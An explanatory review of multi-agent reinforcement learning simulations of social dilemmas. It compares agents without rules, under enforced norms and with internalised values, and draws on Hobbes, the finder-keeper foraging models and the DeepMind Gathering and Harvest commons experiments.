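# Simulated societies of self-interested learning agents: without rules, under enforced norms and with internalised values

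## The agents, the dilemmas and the three conditions compared

A simulated society is a computer model in which several artificial agents share an environment, often a small grid world with food in it, and affect one another through their actions. Researchers use these models to study how individuals who each look after themselves can live together without fighting over everything or using up what they share, which is an old problem in political theory. In many recent models, the agents start with no skills. Each is a self-interested learning agent, meaning that it adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase its own reward and gives no weight to the rewards of others.

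The environments are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do so. The standard example is a shared fishing ground. Each boat gains from an extra catch, but the whole fleet bears the loss of breeding stock, and a crew that holds back alone just leaves more fish for the others.

Researchers compare how agents behave in such a dilemma under three conditions. In the state of nature, nobody enforces a rule and no agent has a built-in motive to restrain itself. Under an enforced norm, an agent that breaks a shared rule risks a penalty. With an internalised value, an agent has a motive to keep the rule even when it expects no penalty.

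### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning, a program, called the agent, learns from a numerical score, called the reward. At every time step the agent receives an observation (what it can see of its surroundings), picks an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. The agent tries different actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward, without being told which action was right.

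A common version is Q-learning. For each observation o and action a, the agent keeps a value Q(o, a), its estimate of all the reward that will follow if it takes a now and acts well afterwards. After each step, it adds the reward it has just received to the highest value it holds for its new observation, and moves the estimate a little towards that sum. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one, so that it can learn what untried actions yield. When the observations are images, there are too many to store a value for each, so a neural network computes the estimates. This is called deep reinforcement learning.

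For several agents at once the formal model is the Markov game. It has a set of states and N players, each with its own actions and usually only a partial view of the state. The present state and the actions of all the players together fix the probabilities of the next state. Each player i also has a reward function of its own, and tries to maximise the expected value of

V_i = r_i(0) + γ·r_i(1) + γ²·r_i(2) + …

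where r_i(t) is its reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. Harm that arrives late therefore weighs little, and the agent also has trouble tracing it back to the action that caused it.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) puts independent learners into such a game. An independent learner uses only its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. This learning method was designed for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. Here the environment changes as the other agents learn, so the group's behaviour is not guaranteed to stabilise. Perolat and colleagues accept this because they want to describe the behaviour that emerges,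 not to find the best learning algorithm.

That aim also separates these models from older mathematical treatments of norms. *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms* (Sontuoso, 2024) distinguishes approaches by what each takes for granted. Game theory identifies which patterns of behaviour would be stable among experienced players. In evolutionary game theory, successful strategies spread through a large population whose members typically do not optimise anything. Learning models follow individual agents as they learn by trial and error which actions benefit them.

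### What simulations take from Hobbes

The term "state of nature" comes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan*, he argues that people are roughly equal in power because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or in league with others. Because their abilities are equal, they have equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies if they cannot both enjoy it. Hobbes names competition, diffidence (fear for one's safety) and glory as the causes of quarrel, and holds that people who live "without a common power to keep them all in awe" are in a condition of war (Standard Ebooks edition). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes* summarises his solution as obedience to an unaccountable sovereign with the power to decide every social and political issue.

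As in Hobbes's account, agents in the simulations have no common power over them, compete for things that two of them cannot both have, and are usually equal in ability. The simulations leave out most of his psychology. A learning agent may come to attack first, as Hobbes's fearful people do, but only because such attacks have raised its reward, and it protects its reputation only if doing so raises its reward. It is also more selfish than the people Hobbes had in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, scholars now widely reject the once dominant view that he based his moral theory on psychological egoism, the doctrine that people act only for their own benefit.

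Some modellers also adopt the political remedy. The thesis *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) treats the state of nature as one in which everyone always defects, meaning that they play selfishly. It then gives modified Q-learning agents an awareness of how their opponents learn and lets them set up a sovereign by majority vote.

### Norms, sanctions and the same zap twice

A norm is a population's shared classification of behaviour as permitted or forbidden, backed by sanctions, internal motives or both. The part about sanctions follows *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), which splits a norm system into a scheme that labels every action as punishable or not and a scheme that penalises agents for the punishable ones. An agent complies when it could break the norm but acts as the norm requires, even if it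 doesn't understand what a rule is. In the paper's experiments, an agent complies if it stays away from the forbidden berries, whatever caused it to do so.

A sanction is a harm that others impose on an agent because it broke a norm. A common device in these simulations is a beam, or "zap", with which one agent disables or hurts another. In the game of Perolat and colleagues, the zap removes its target for 25 steps. Agents learn to use it to keep rivals away from scarce apples, and because the game has no norm, this is aggression. Köster and colleagues give their agents a similar beam but add a rule against eating a certain berry, and an agent that eats one is marked by a change of colour that the others can see. The shooter always loses 20 points, but gains 35 if the target is marked, for a net gain of 15. The target loses 35 points whether or not it is marked, but the hit is a sanction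 only if it is linked to the shared rule; otherwise it is an assault.

In practice, it can be hard to tell zaps meant as sanctions from other zaps. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) compare the zap with a car horn, which drivers use both to rebuke and to warn. In their formal model, they stipulate which events count as sanctions and assume that all agents know this. But agents in their environments also have a competitive reason to zap, to get to the berries first, so a count of zaps is weak evidence about norms without knowing whom the agents zap and after what events.

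Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, object to treating a sanction as a quantity of punishment. They call behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, provided the pattern holds among strangers and not just within a family or a circle of friends. In their account, a sanction works largely by informing everyone who sees it or hears of it. For example, telling a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully does not punish the prime minister, but it teaches the friend something about how prime ministers ought to behave. Similarly, the simulation and laboratory study *Punish and Voice* found that punishment raises cooperation when a signal of the norm comes with it. The objection is strongest for agents built on language models, which can read a rebuke, whereas an agent that learns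 only from its own reward registers a sanction simply as a loss.

Enforcement means detecting and sanctioning violations, whether by peers, by an authority or through reputation. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, distinguish regulated enforcement, in which an agent can break the norm but may be sanctioned (such as a fine for stealing apples), from regimented enforcement, in which it cannot break the norm at all (such as a fence around the orchard). Regimentation is more reliable where it is feasible, but it leaves no room for compliance in the sense just defined, since the agents have no choice to make. Some designers build regimentation into the agent itself. NoA, one of the architectures that Yan and colleagues review, removes every action that violates an adopted norm before the agent chooses, which resembles conscience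 but is closer to a physical barrier.

An agent with an internalised value can still violate the norm, but it has a motive of its own not to. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes this as a motive to comply as an ultimate end, and proposes measuring it by how strongly compliance depends on extrinsic (external) reward. If an agent stops complying as soon as the penalties stop, it had only learned to avoid penalties. Most real motivation is probably a mixture of intrinsic and extrinsic motives.

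### One formula for three conditions

A single expression for what agent i learns to maximise at each step covers all three cases:

u_i = r_i − s_i + m_i

Here r_i is the extrinsic reward from the environment, such as food collected or points scored. The term s_i represents the sanctions the agent receives, and m_i is its intrinsic reward, an extra term that can reward fairness, the welfare of others or obedience to a norm. In the state of nature, s_i and m_i are both zero, and losses to a rival's aggression reduce r_i. An enforced norm makes s_i positive for violators who get caught. An internalised value makes m_i negative when the agent breaks the norm, or positive when the agent follows it.

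Published models define these terms differently. Vinitsky and colleagues add an intrinsic reward for zapping those whom the group would zap, so their agents have an intrinsic motive to enforce norms but still comply to avoid being zapped. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) defines a selfish agent as one with no intrinsic reward. Its duty-based agent receives a reward of −ξ whenever it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and zero otherwise. The duty-based agent learns only from this moral reward, not from the game payoff.

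The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, are enough to show how the three conditions differ. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version Tennant and colleagues use, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

Without rules, a player who defects gets 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Defecting gains 1 whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

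If a defector pays a fine f with probability p, the average payoff for defecting falls by p × f, and cooperation becomes the better choice once p × f exceeds 1. A fine of 5 with a 30 per cent chance of detection lowers the payoff by 1.5 on average, which is enough. At 10 per cent, the same fine lowers it by only 0.5, and defection is again the better choice. An internal penalty c, which the agent bears every time it defects, makes cooperation the better choice whenever c exceeds 1, regardless of the chance of detection.

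| Condition | Defect against a cooperator (cooperating pays 3) | Defect against a defector (cooperating pays 0) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 1 | Defect |
| Fine of 5, detection 30% | 2.5 | −0.5 | Cooperate |
| Fine of 5, detection 10% | 3.5 | 0.5 | Defect |
| Internal cost of 1.5, any detection rate | 2.5 | −0.5 | Cooperate |

The second and fourth rows contain the same numbers, so while detection stays at 30 per cent, nobody could tell from their choices which agent fears the fine and which has the internal cost. Their choices differ only when someone lowers p. The two motives also add up, so cooperation is best when p × f + c exceeds 1. A weak conscience (c = 0.6) combined with weak policing (p × f = 0.5) is therefore enough to make cooperation the best choice, though neither would be enough alone.

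This calculation covers a single round and leaves out the cost of catching and fining a defector. It also assumes that the players know p and f. Some simulated agents do, such as those in a model mentioned by Yan and colleagues, which weigh the cost of a violation against the probability of detection. A reinforcement learner has to discover both from the fines it receives. A fine of 50 with a 3 per cent chance of detection has the same average cost as the fine of 5 at 30 per cent, but 97 out of 100 defections go unpunished, so a learner may take a long time to notice that defection does not pay.

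### Four measures of a society

One agent's score is a poor measure of the state of a group, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures along with their commons experiment. In the formulas below, R_i is the total reward of agent i over an episode of T steps, with N agents. Each formula is for one episode, and researchers average the results over many.

Efficiency: U = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / T

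Perolat and colleagues describe this as an average over players, but their formula divides by the number of steps, so it gives the whole group's reward per step. Researchers must also decide whether to count sanctions and intrinsic rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues include the punishment that agents receive in their measure of collective return, because others impose it, but leave out the intrinsic reward, because it models an internal drive. If they counted it, a designer could make any society look more efficient just by raising the bonus for good conduct.

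Equality: E = 1 − (sum of |R_i − R_j| over all ordered pairs i, j) / (2N × sum of all R_i)

The fraction is the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. E is 1 when all agents earn the same and 1/N when one agent earns everything. It ignores the level of income. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both score 1, although the players earn three times as much when they cooperate. Heavy fines can make returns negative and push E above 1, its value for perfect equality. If two players defect and one of them pays the fine of 5, their returns are −4 and 1, and E is about 1.83. Perolat and colleagues avoid this problem because their beam takes no points away.

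Sustainability: S = (t_1 + t_2 + … + t_N) / N

Here t_i is the average time step at which agent i collects its rewards. S is about 500 if a group harvests steadily through a 1,000-step episode, and about 200 if it harvests steadily but exhausts the resource by step 400.

Peace: P = (N × T − total steps that agents spend in time-out) / T

P is the average number of agents still in play. Twelve agents who never zap one another score 12, and each hit that removes an agent for 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode lowers the score by 0.025. P does not depend on why an agent fired, so a group that zaps only thieves can have the same P as a group that zaps its competitors.

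## Aggression among foragers with fixed strategies

Some early simulations of norms and aggression used agents that did not learn. The programmer gave each agent a rule for when to attack, and the agent kept it until the run ended. Such models can show what happens to a society when some or all of its members follow a norm, but not how anyone comes to respect one.

Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi published an influential model of this kind in 1995. In *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (1998), Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci extended it by letting agents remember who ignores the norm and later tell each other.

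### The finder-keeper norm

*Introducing Emotions into the Computational Study of Social Norms* (Staller and Petta, 2001) describes the original world as a 10-by-10 grid whose opposite edges join, with 50 agents and 25 food items scattered at random. Each agent starts with a strength of 40, and eating a food item adds 20. An agent sees the four adjoining cells and can smell food two steps away. On each turn it takes the first available option from a fixed list: eat, move to free food it can see, move to food it can smell, attack a neighbour that is eating, move at random, or stay put.

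A move uses 1 point of strength. A meal takes two turns, during which others can attack the eater. An attack takes 4 points from both the attacker and the eater, and the stronger of the two gets the food. If they are equally strong, the eater keeps it. After the meal, a new food item appears in a random cell.

The agents differ only in their rule for attacking. Blind agents attack any eater if they find no free food. Strategic agents attack only eaters that are no stronger than themselves. Normative agents follow the finder-keeper norm, under which a food item belongs to whoever is next to it when it appears. According to *Reputation for Complex Societies* (Giardini, Conte and Paolucci, 2017), an item can have up to five owners, and every agent knows who they are. Normative agents never attack an agent that is eating its own food, but they may attack one that is eating food it does not own.

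Castelfranchi and colleagues report these results for populations in which all 50 agents follow the same rule. They are averages over 100 matches of 2,000 turns.

| Population | Mean strength at the end | Standard deviation of strength among agents | Attacks per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4287 | 1443 | 9235 |
| Strategic | 4727 | 1775 | 4634 |
| Normative | 5585 | 604 | 3018 |

The original table labels the measure of inequality "Var", but Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, says it is a standard deviation, not a variance. Hales also describes the strength figure as a total, whereas Giardini and colleagues call it an average. It must be an average, because the table gives a standard deviation of 1,443 for the blind agents. If the 50 agents had only 4,287 points in total, the standard deviation could not exceed about 600, even if one agent held them all.

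The normative population is the strongest, the most equal and the least violent. Much of its lead in strength over the blind population comes from less fighting. Each attack destroys 8 points, so 6,217 fewer attacks account for about 995 points per agent per match, out of a lead of 1,298. Its lead over the strategic population is 858 points, and fewer attacks account for only about 259 of them. Interrupted meals probably explain much of the rest, since agents gain nothing from food that keeps changing hands. The strategic population is also the most unequal, because its agents rob weaker agents and avoid stronger ones.

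In *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies*, Saam and Harrer (1999) classify the norm in this model as a built-in constraint, which a normative agent cannot break. The table therefore shows what a society gains if everyone respects property, but does not explain why a self-interested agent would.

### Cheaters and gossip

When half the agents are strategic and half are normative, the strategic agents, or cheaters, end up with more than twice the strength of the normative ones. Even blind agents end up stronger than normative agents, by 5,221 to 4,124. Normative agents spare owners who would not spare them, so the norm puts only them at a disadvantage.

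The strength figures are in the same order as the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents do best as cheaters among norm-followers (5,897), next best when everyone follows the norm (5,585), worse when everyone is strategic (4,727) and worst as norm-followers among cheaters (2,634). An agent able to learn would probably drop the norm, although these figures are group averages and do not measure exactly what a single agent would gain by switching.

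Castelfranchi and colleagues then gave the norm-followers a memory. In Hales's description, an agent that is attacked while eating its own food permanently marks the attacker as a cheater. It then treats the cheater as a strategic agent would, attacking whenever the cheater is no stronger than itself. In a further version, norm-followers also gossip by copying the list of known cheaters from any neighbour they believe to be respectful.

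| What norm-followers know | Strength of cheaters | Strength of norm-followers | Attacks by cheaters | Attacks by norm-followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others | 5897 | 2634 | 3168 | 2034 |
| Their own experience | 5973 | 3764 | 3142 | 1284 |
| Their own experience and gossip | 4968 | 4734 | 2417 | 2031 |

Memory alone helps the norm-followers but leaves them far behind, because each of them has to be attacked by a cheater before it can identify that cheater. With 25 agents on each side, it takes 625 attacks for every norm-follower to identify every cheater. If the norm-followers tell each other who attacked them, 25 attacks can be enough. This gossip cuts the cheaters' average lead to 234 points, which is less than the typical variation between runs (about 300 points).

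Gossip hardly changed the total number of attacks or the mean strength of all 50 agents, which was about 4,870 with memory alone and 4,850 with gossip. However, the norm-followers attacked more, the cheaters attacked less, and about 1,000 points per agent moved from one group to the other. This fits the conclusion of Castelfranchi and colleagues that reputation redistributes the burden of following the norm. Giardini and colleagues add that gossip evens out the results only if the two groups are equal in number.

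Saam and Harrer argue that attacks on known cheaters only look like sanctions. In their view, the finder-keeper norm never applied to the cheaters, so cheaters cannot violate it. If anyone breaks the norm, it is the norm-followers who rob a cheater of its own food. The attacks do harm cheaters for their past behaviour, but they cannot deter cheating because cheaters in this model cannot change their strategy.

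Castelfranchi and colleagues found that normative agents do better in crowded worlds than in easier conditions. This is probably because agents consider attacking only when they cannot see or smell free food. Where food is plentiful, the norm rarely changes what they do. In a crowded world, agents often have no free food within reach, so a rule that prevents fights helps more. But without gossip, norm-followers did worse than cheaters even at extreme densities.

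Hales rebuilt the model with agents that act one at a time in random order. Gossip still narrowed the gap, though less than before; cheaters scored 4,317 and norm-followers 3,880. He then had the agents judge whole groups, so that one member's attack gave the whole group a bad reputation. When he put the cheaters in one group and the norm-followers in another, the norm-followers won by 4,559 to 3,730, because they could identify all 25 cheaters from a single attack.

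That result depended on perfectly sorted groups. When Hales swapped one agent from each group, both groups soon had a bad reputation and all the agents began to behave strategically. The cheaters led again, by 4,146 to 3,993, and inequality among the norm-followers more than doubled. The agents in all these versions also report truthfully and never forgive, so the simulations don't test reputations that can recover or that agents learn to manage.

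### Whether the norm still equalises

Conte and Castelfranchi concluded that the finder-keeper norm reduces inequality as well as aggression. Saam and Harrer suspected that this holds only in a society where everyone starts equal and nobody inherits. They first reproduced the original pattern with agents that act in sequence, then changed how agents acquire wealth and pass it on.

In one experiment, each agent had a chance every 100 turns to pair up with a neighbour. The two pooled their strength, divided it between two children and died. The children received either equal shares or 90 and 10 per cent. In another experiment, food became more valuable if it landed on a strong agent's cell. An agent of strength s received an item worth

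v = 20 + β(s − 40)

with a minimum of 20. A larger β gives the strong a greater advantage. The agents could eat only 20 points' worth at a time, except in a last variant without that limit.

The table below gives the standard deviation of strength in each population. The number in brackets is the standard deviation divided by the population's mean strength.

| Conditions | Blind | Strategic | Normative |
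|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original model | 1690 (0.35) | 1967 (0.33) | 404 (0.05) |
| Inheritance, equal shares | 202 (0.04) | 244 (0.04) | 77 (0.01) |
| Inheritance, 90 and 10 per cent | 7662 (1.58) | 9304 (1.56) | 11392 (1.54) |
| Richer food for the strong, β = 0.2 | 4832 (0.90) | 6070 (0.78) | 2275 (0.27) |
| Richer food for the strong, β = 10 | 7651 (1.15) | 8453 (0.96) | 7879 (0.87) |
| β = 0.0375, no limit on meals | 192707 (0.78) | 224561 (0.80) | 331122 (0.39) |

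When inheritance is unequal, the normative population has the largest standard deviation of the three. Saam and Harrer conclude that the norm increases inequality in such a society, an argument they trace to Marx. They draw the same conclusion for highly unequal food, where the blind population has the smallest standard deviation.

This conclusion depends on measuring inequality in absolute points. The normative populations are also the richest, and a richer society has larger gaps even if everyone's share of the total stays the same. Relative to mean strength, inequality is almost identical in the three populations under unequal inheritance, and the normative population is still the most equal under unequal food. The experiments do establish the narrower conclusion that the norm equalises by preventing theft, so it can do little about inequality that comes from inheritance. The norm still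 reduced fighting in all of these conditions, with about 1,800 attacks per match under unequal inheritance against 14,000 in the blind population.

Saam and Harrer also added enforcement. The norm-followers became an in-group that started with more strength than the cheaters. They contributed a small tax, which an extra agent shared out among everyone. When an in-group member saw a cheater attack next to it, it gave up 4 points to take 6 from the cheater. It also gained a point of power, which made its future food richer.

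This put the norm-followers slightly ahead of blind agents, by 3,717 to 3,437. They lost heavily to strategic agents, by 2,086 to 6,195, because their richer food made them more rewarding to rob. Saam and Harrer consider the model incomplete because its agents accumulate power but never spend it.

### Fear and alliances in place of property

A population can also fight little without any norm, if its members are afraid of each other. Patrzyk and Takáč (2017), in *Cooperation Via Intimidation*, model agents of unequal strength who meet in pairs, play a Prisoner's Dilemma and may then fight. An agent cooperates if it feels weaker than its partner and defects if it feels stronger. The probability that it feels stronger is

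p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8d))

where d is its own strength minus the strength it attributes to the partner. Eight observers watch each pair. They and the loser remember the winner of a fight as tough and overrate its strength from then on.

This error can produce cooperation. Two equally strong agents with no reputation each feel stronger half the time, so both cooperate in a quarter of their meetings. If each overrates the other by three standard deviations of strength, each feels stronger only about 8 per cent of the time, and both cooperate in about 84 per cent of meetings. They cooperate because each usually believes it is the weaker one, not because either has scruples about exploiting a weaker partner.

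As in the foraging model, agents do not learn strategies, but here strategies can spread by inheritance. After 200 rounds a new generation replaces the old, and the strategies that earned more become more common. Pacifists never fight, avengers attack defectors, bullies attack cooperators and harassers attack everyone. Harassers did best in small populations, because beating weak partners who had cooperated was an easy way to look tough. Harassers do not distinguish between permitted and forbidden behaviour when they attack, so the resulting order involves no norm.

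In a run with 50 agents where reputation had a strong effect, both players cooperated in 75 per cent of games, compared with about 20 per cent on average when reputation had no effect. Fights were rare. With 500 agents, mutual cooperation dropped to 24 per cent. Most partners were strangers, and in most games the stronger player exploited the weaker.

Unlike in the finder-keeper model, gossip made no noticeable difference, though Patrzyk and Takáč only compared telling 5 agents about a fight with telling 20, and had no version without gossip. Every meeting had eight witnesses, so gossip probably added little to what agents in a small population already knew.

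In their second model, observers can join in. Rangers side with cooperators against defectors, while thugs side with defectors. The side with the greater total strength usually wins, and punishers lose far fewer points when their side is larger. A punisher who would lose 6 points acting alone loses 6/3², or about 0.67, in a group of three. Rangers thus enforce a norm about whom to attack and follow it themselves.

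Rangers who cooperated with everyone lost to thugs in populations of every size, because thugs could exploit them freely. Rangers could win only if they defected against known defectors. With that rule, or a stricter one that also targeted agents who stayed out of fights, they took over in 65 per cent of repeated runs with 50 or 100 agents. In one run with 100 agents, both players cooperated in 86 per cent of games, a higher rate than with fear alone.

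With 500 agents the thugs always won, and in one such run nearly 98 per cent of games ended in mutual defection. A ranger can remember only 50 others, so in a large population it keeps cooperating with defectors it does not recognise. Patrzyk and Takáč drew partners at random from the whole population, and they expect cooperation to hold up better in a large society whose members mostly deal with their neighbours.

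## Learning agents without rules

Learning agents start without a rule for when to attack, unlike the simulated foragers of the 1990s. In 2017, two overlapping teams led by researchers at the AI company DeepMind published the experiments that later work has built on. Their agents were independent deep Q-learners that were rewarded only for getting food.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates by choosing the action labelled "cooperate". In a fishery or on a hunt, people cooperate through a long series of actions that they have to learn how to carry out. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two games to study this difference. They call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma if it allows cooperative and selfish policies whose long-run returns satisfy the same inequalities as the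 payoffs of a simple social dilemma.

In Gathering, two players collect apples for 1,000 steps. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a fixed number of steps. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits take the other player out of the game for a set time. A hit doesn't change either player's score, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the number of times the agents fired divided by the time both were in play. They trained agents for 40 million steps under different combinations of apple regrowth time and time-out length. The agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and were less aggressive when apples were plentiful or time-outs were short. These differences usually appeared early in training and lasted. When the firing rate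 changed with further training, it almost always rose.

Both settings affect how much a player gains by removing its rival. Suppose a player can collect at most 10 apples in 100 steps. If only 10 grow back in that time, two players get 5 each, and removing the rival for all 100 steps doubles the shooter's harvest. If 20 or more grow back, both players already collect their maximum, so removing the rival gains nothing. A shorter time-out also reduces the gain, because the shooter has the apples to itself for less time. When 10 apples grow back per 100 steps, a 10-step time-out gains the shooter only half an apple, which may not make up for the time spent aiming. Leibo and colleagues call the time-out the "cost of conflict", although it falls only on the victim.

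*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* tested whether Gathering is a dilemma by pairing learned policies in all combinations and averaging the scores. It treated policies learned in plentiful worlds with short time-outs as cooperative and those learned in scarce worlds with long time-outs as selfish. Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperative agent did worst against a selfish one, because the selfish agent kept removing it from the game. A selfish agent did somewhat better against another selfish one, since the two took turns zapping each other and each had some time alone with the apples.

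In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The measure of selfishness is two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, so it is 1 if the wolves always hunt alone and 0 if they always hunt together. A larger bonus for capturing together or a wider capture distance led to more joint hunting. The wolves cooperated either by meeting first and then hunting together, or by one finding the prey and waiting for the other.

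### Why greater capacity had opposite effects

Leibo and colleagues also changed the agents themselves, with these effects:

| Change to the agents | Aggression in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on later rewards | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

The effect of network size depends on which behaviour is harder to learn, and in both Gathering and Wolfpack the larger network learned more of the harder one. To zap a rival in Gathering, an agent has to track a moving target and aim at it, whereas it can collect apples while almost ignoring the other player. A small network can therefore learn to be peaceful but has trouble learning to fight. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler because hunting together requires an agent to keep track of its partner.

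A payoff table cannot show this, because it treats cooperating and defecting as equally easy. The explanation is plausible, but Leibo and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results and compared only two network sizes. If it is right, a wider beam should reduce the difference between small and large networks in Gathering by making aiming easier, but they did not test this.

Patience probably made the agents in Gathering more aggressive because a zap benefits the shooter only later, when it collects apples while its rival is gone. Even patient agents stayed peaceful when apples were very plentiful. More stored experience helped agents learn to dodge the beam more than it helped them learn to aim it, and it gave the wolves more chances to learn to coordinate.

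DeepMind's summary, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), presents the trained agents as an approximation of economists' perfectly rational actor. In the paper itself, Leibo and colleagues claim more cautiously that their model covers only the part of cooperation that comes from habit rather than deliberation. This claim fits the agents better, because each had a small network and did not reason about how the other was learning.

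### Collapse and recovery in a shared resource

In Gathering, apples grow back at the same speed no matter how many the players pick, so overpicking cannot permanently reduce the supply, though players can still fight over it. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, regrowth depends on how many apples remain nearby. The waiting times below follow from the probabilities.

| Apples within a distance of 2 | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
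|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No regrowth |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

A patch with one apple left regrows ten times more slowly than a patch with five, and if agents take the last apple, nothing grows there until the next episode. An agent playing alone on a small map learned to harvest almost optimally, because the full loss from overharvesting fell on it. When several agents played, Perolat and colleagues observed three phases of learning.

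The experimenters call the first phase, which lasted about 900 episodes, naivety. At first the agents moved at random and picked up the apples they came across. The stock stayed healthy, and the group's total harvest was close to the highest it would ever reach. The agents gained nothing from zapping and fired less and less. Part of this decline may have happened without learning. The beam is one of eight actions, so an agent acting at random fires on one step in eight, and the experimenters gradually reduced the share of random actions from 100 to 10 per cent.

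In the second phase, called tragedy, the agents had become so good at finding apples that they stripped the map about halfway through an episode. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when its members were acting at random.

The third phase, maturity, began around episode 1,500. When apples were very scarce, agents discovered that they could zap a rival and take the apples it would have eaten. Over time, they also began to zap each other when apples were less scarce. Peace declined steadily, but the harvest recovered to slightly above its original level, and the apples lasted through the whole episode.

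Fighting preserved the apples because it reduced the number of agents harvesting at once. The remaining agents could pick freely without exhausting the stock. Perolat and colleagues also trained agents without the beam, so that they could not hurt each other. These agents often exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and their sustainability score was considerably lower. This is good evidence for the explanation, since the beam was the only difference between the two experiments.

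### Territory and inequality

Zapping also allows an agent to take over part of the map. In one experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. It learned to patrol a small area and drive the others out. It harvested sustainably there, because the others were not around to take the apples it left. The eleven unarmed agents depleted the rest of the map and earned less.

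In the next experiments, all twelve agents had the beam, but the map was divided into walled regions. Where each region had a single entrance, an agent that learned early to guard it could take most of the rewards for a long time. Where regions had several entrances or no walls, the harvest was more equal, and learning first brought no lasting advantage. Perolat and colleagues found that the other agents eventually caught up with the early learner on the map whose four regions were equally productive, but never did on a map where one region was richer than the rest.

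In the foraging model with fixed strategies, property made the population more equal because all agents respected each other's claims to food. In the commons game, an agent owns only what it can defend, and whoever learns to defend the best land first gets rich. Excluding others protects the apples in both the open and the walled maps, but it produces lasting differences in wealth only where the map makes exclusion easy.

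Perolat and colleagues also compared the returns of agents that zap and agents that do not, varying the number of each. Late in training, an agent earned more by zapping no matter how many others did so. The stable outcome is therefore that everyone zaps. But average returns were highest when seven of the agents did not zap, so the agents ended up zapping more than was best for the group. One agent stopping on its own would not help, because once more than five agents had stopped, each additional one that did so raised the returns of the remaining zappers and lowered those of the other agents that had stopped.

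### How reliable the recovery is

Later experiments confirm the collapse more consistently than the recovery. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the 2017 pattern with deep Q-learning. They then trained selfish agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that adjusts the policy directly, using only recent experience. These agents depleted the apples and never recovered, even after longer training and with different settings.

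A deep Q-learner stores old experiences and keeps learning from them. Caftory and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that PPO agents get stuck because all their recent experience comes from a ruined map once everyone is greedy. PPO's failure was convenient for them because they wanted a baseline for their own training method. However, their successful reproduction with deep Q-learning makes a fault in their version of the game a less likely cause.

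Deep Q-learning does not guarantee recovery either. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) trained ten selfish deep Q-learners in the commons game, which many researchers now call Harvest. The average harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent early in training, then fell to about 50. The average step at which agents collected apples fell from about 480 to 260. If they harvested at a steady rate, an average of 260 would mean the apples ran out around step 520. Wu reports no later recovery, although the experiment ran for more than 5,000 episodes and the agents of Perolat and colleagues had begun to recover by episode 1,500. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results diverged.

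The studies also describe the recovery differently. Caftory and colleagues summarise the last phase as agents balancing immediate reward against preserving the apples. Wu attributes the recovery to agents excluding competitors, not to voluntary restraint. The 2017 experiment without the beam supports Wu's description, since agents there had the same incentive to preserve the apples but could not remove each other, and they did much worse.

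### Cooperation without a norm

Selfish learners can also cooperate if their treatment of others affects how others treat them later, as it can in repeated games. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which two Q-learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Cooperation was high when the players gave weight to both past experience and future rewards. They settled on win-stay, lose-shift, which means repeating an action that brought a high reward and changing one that did not. Players that gave little weight to future rewards but retained what they had learned cooperated at a moderate level. Players that quickly overwrote what they had learned mostly defected.

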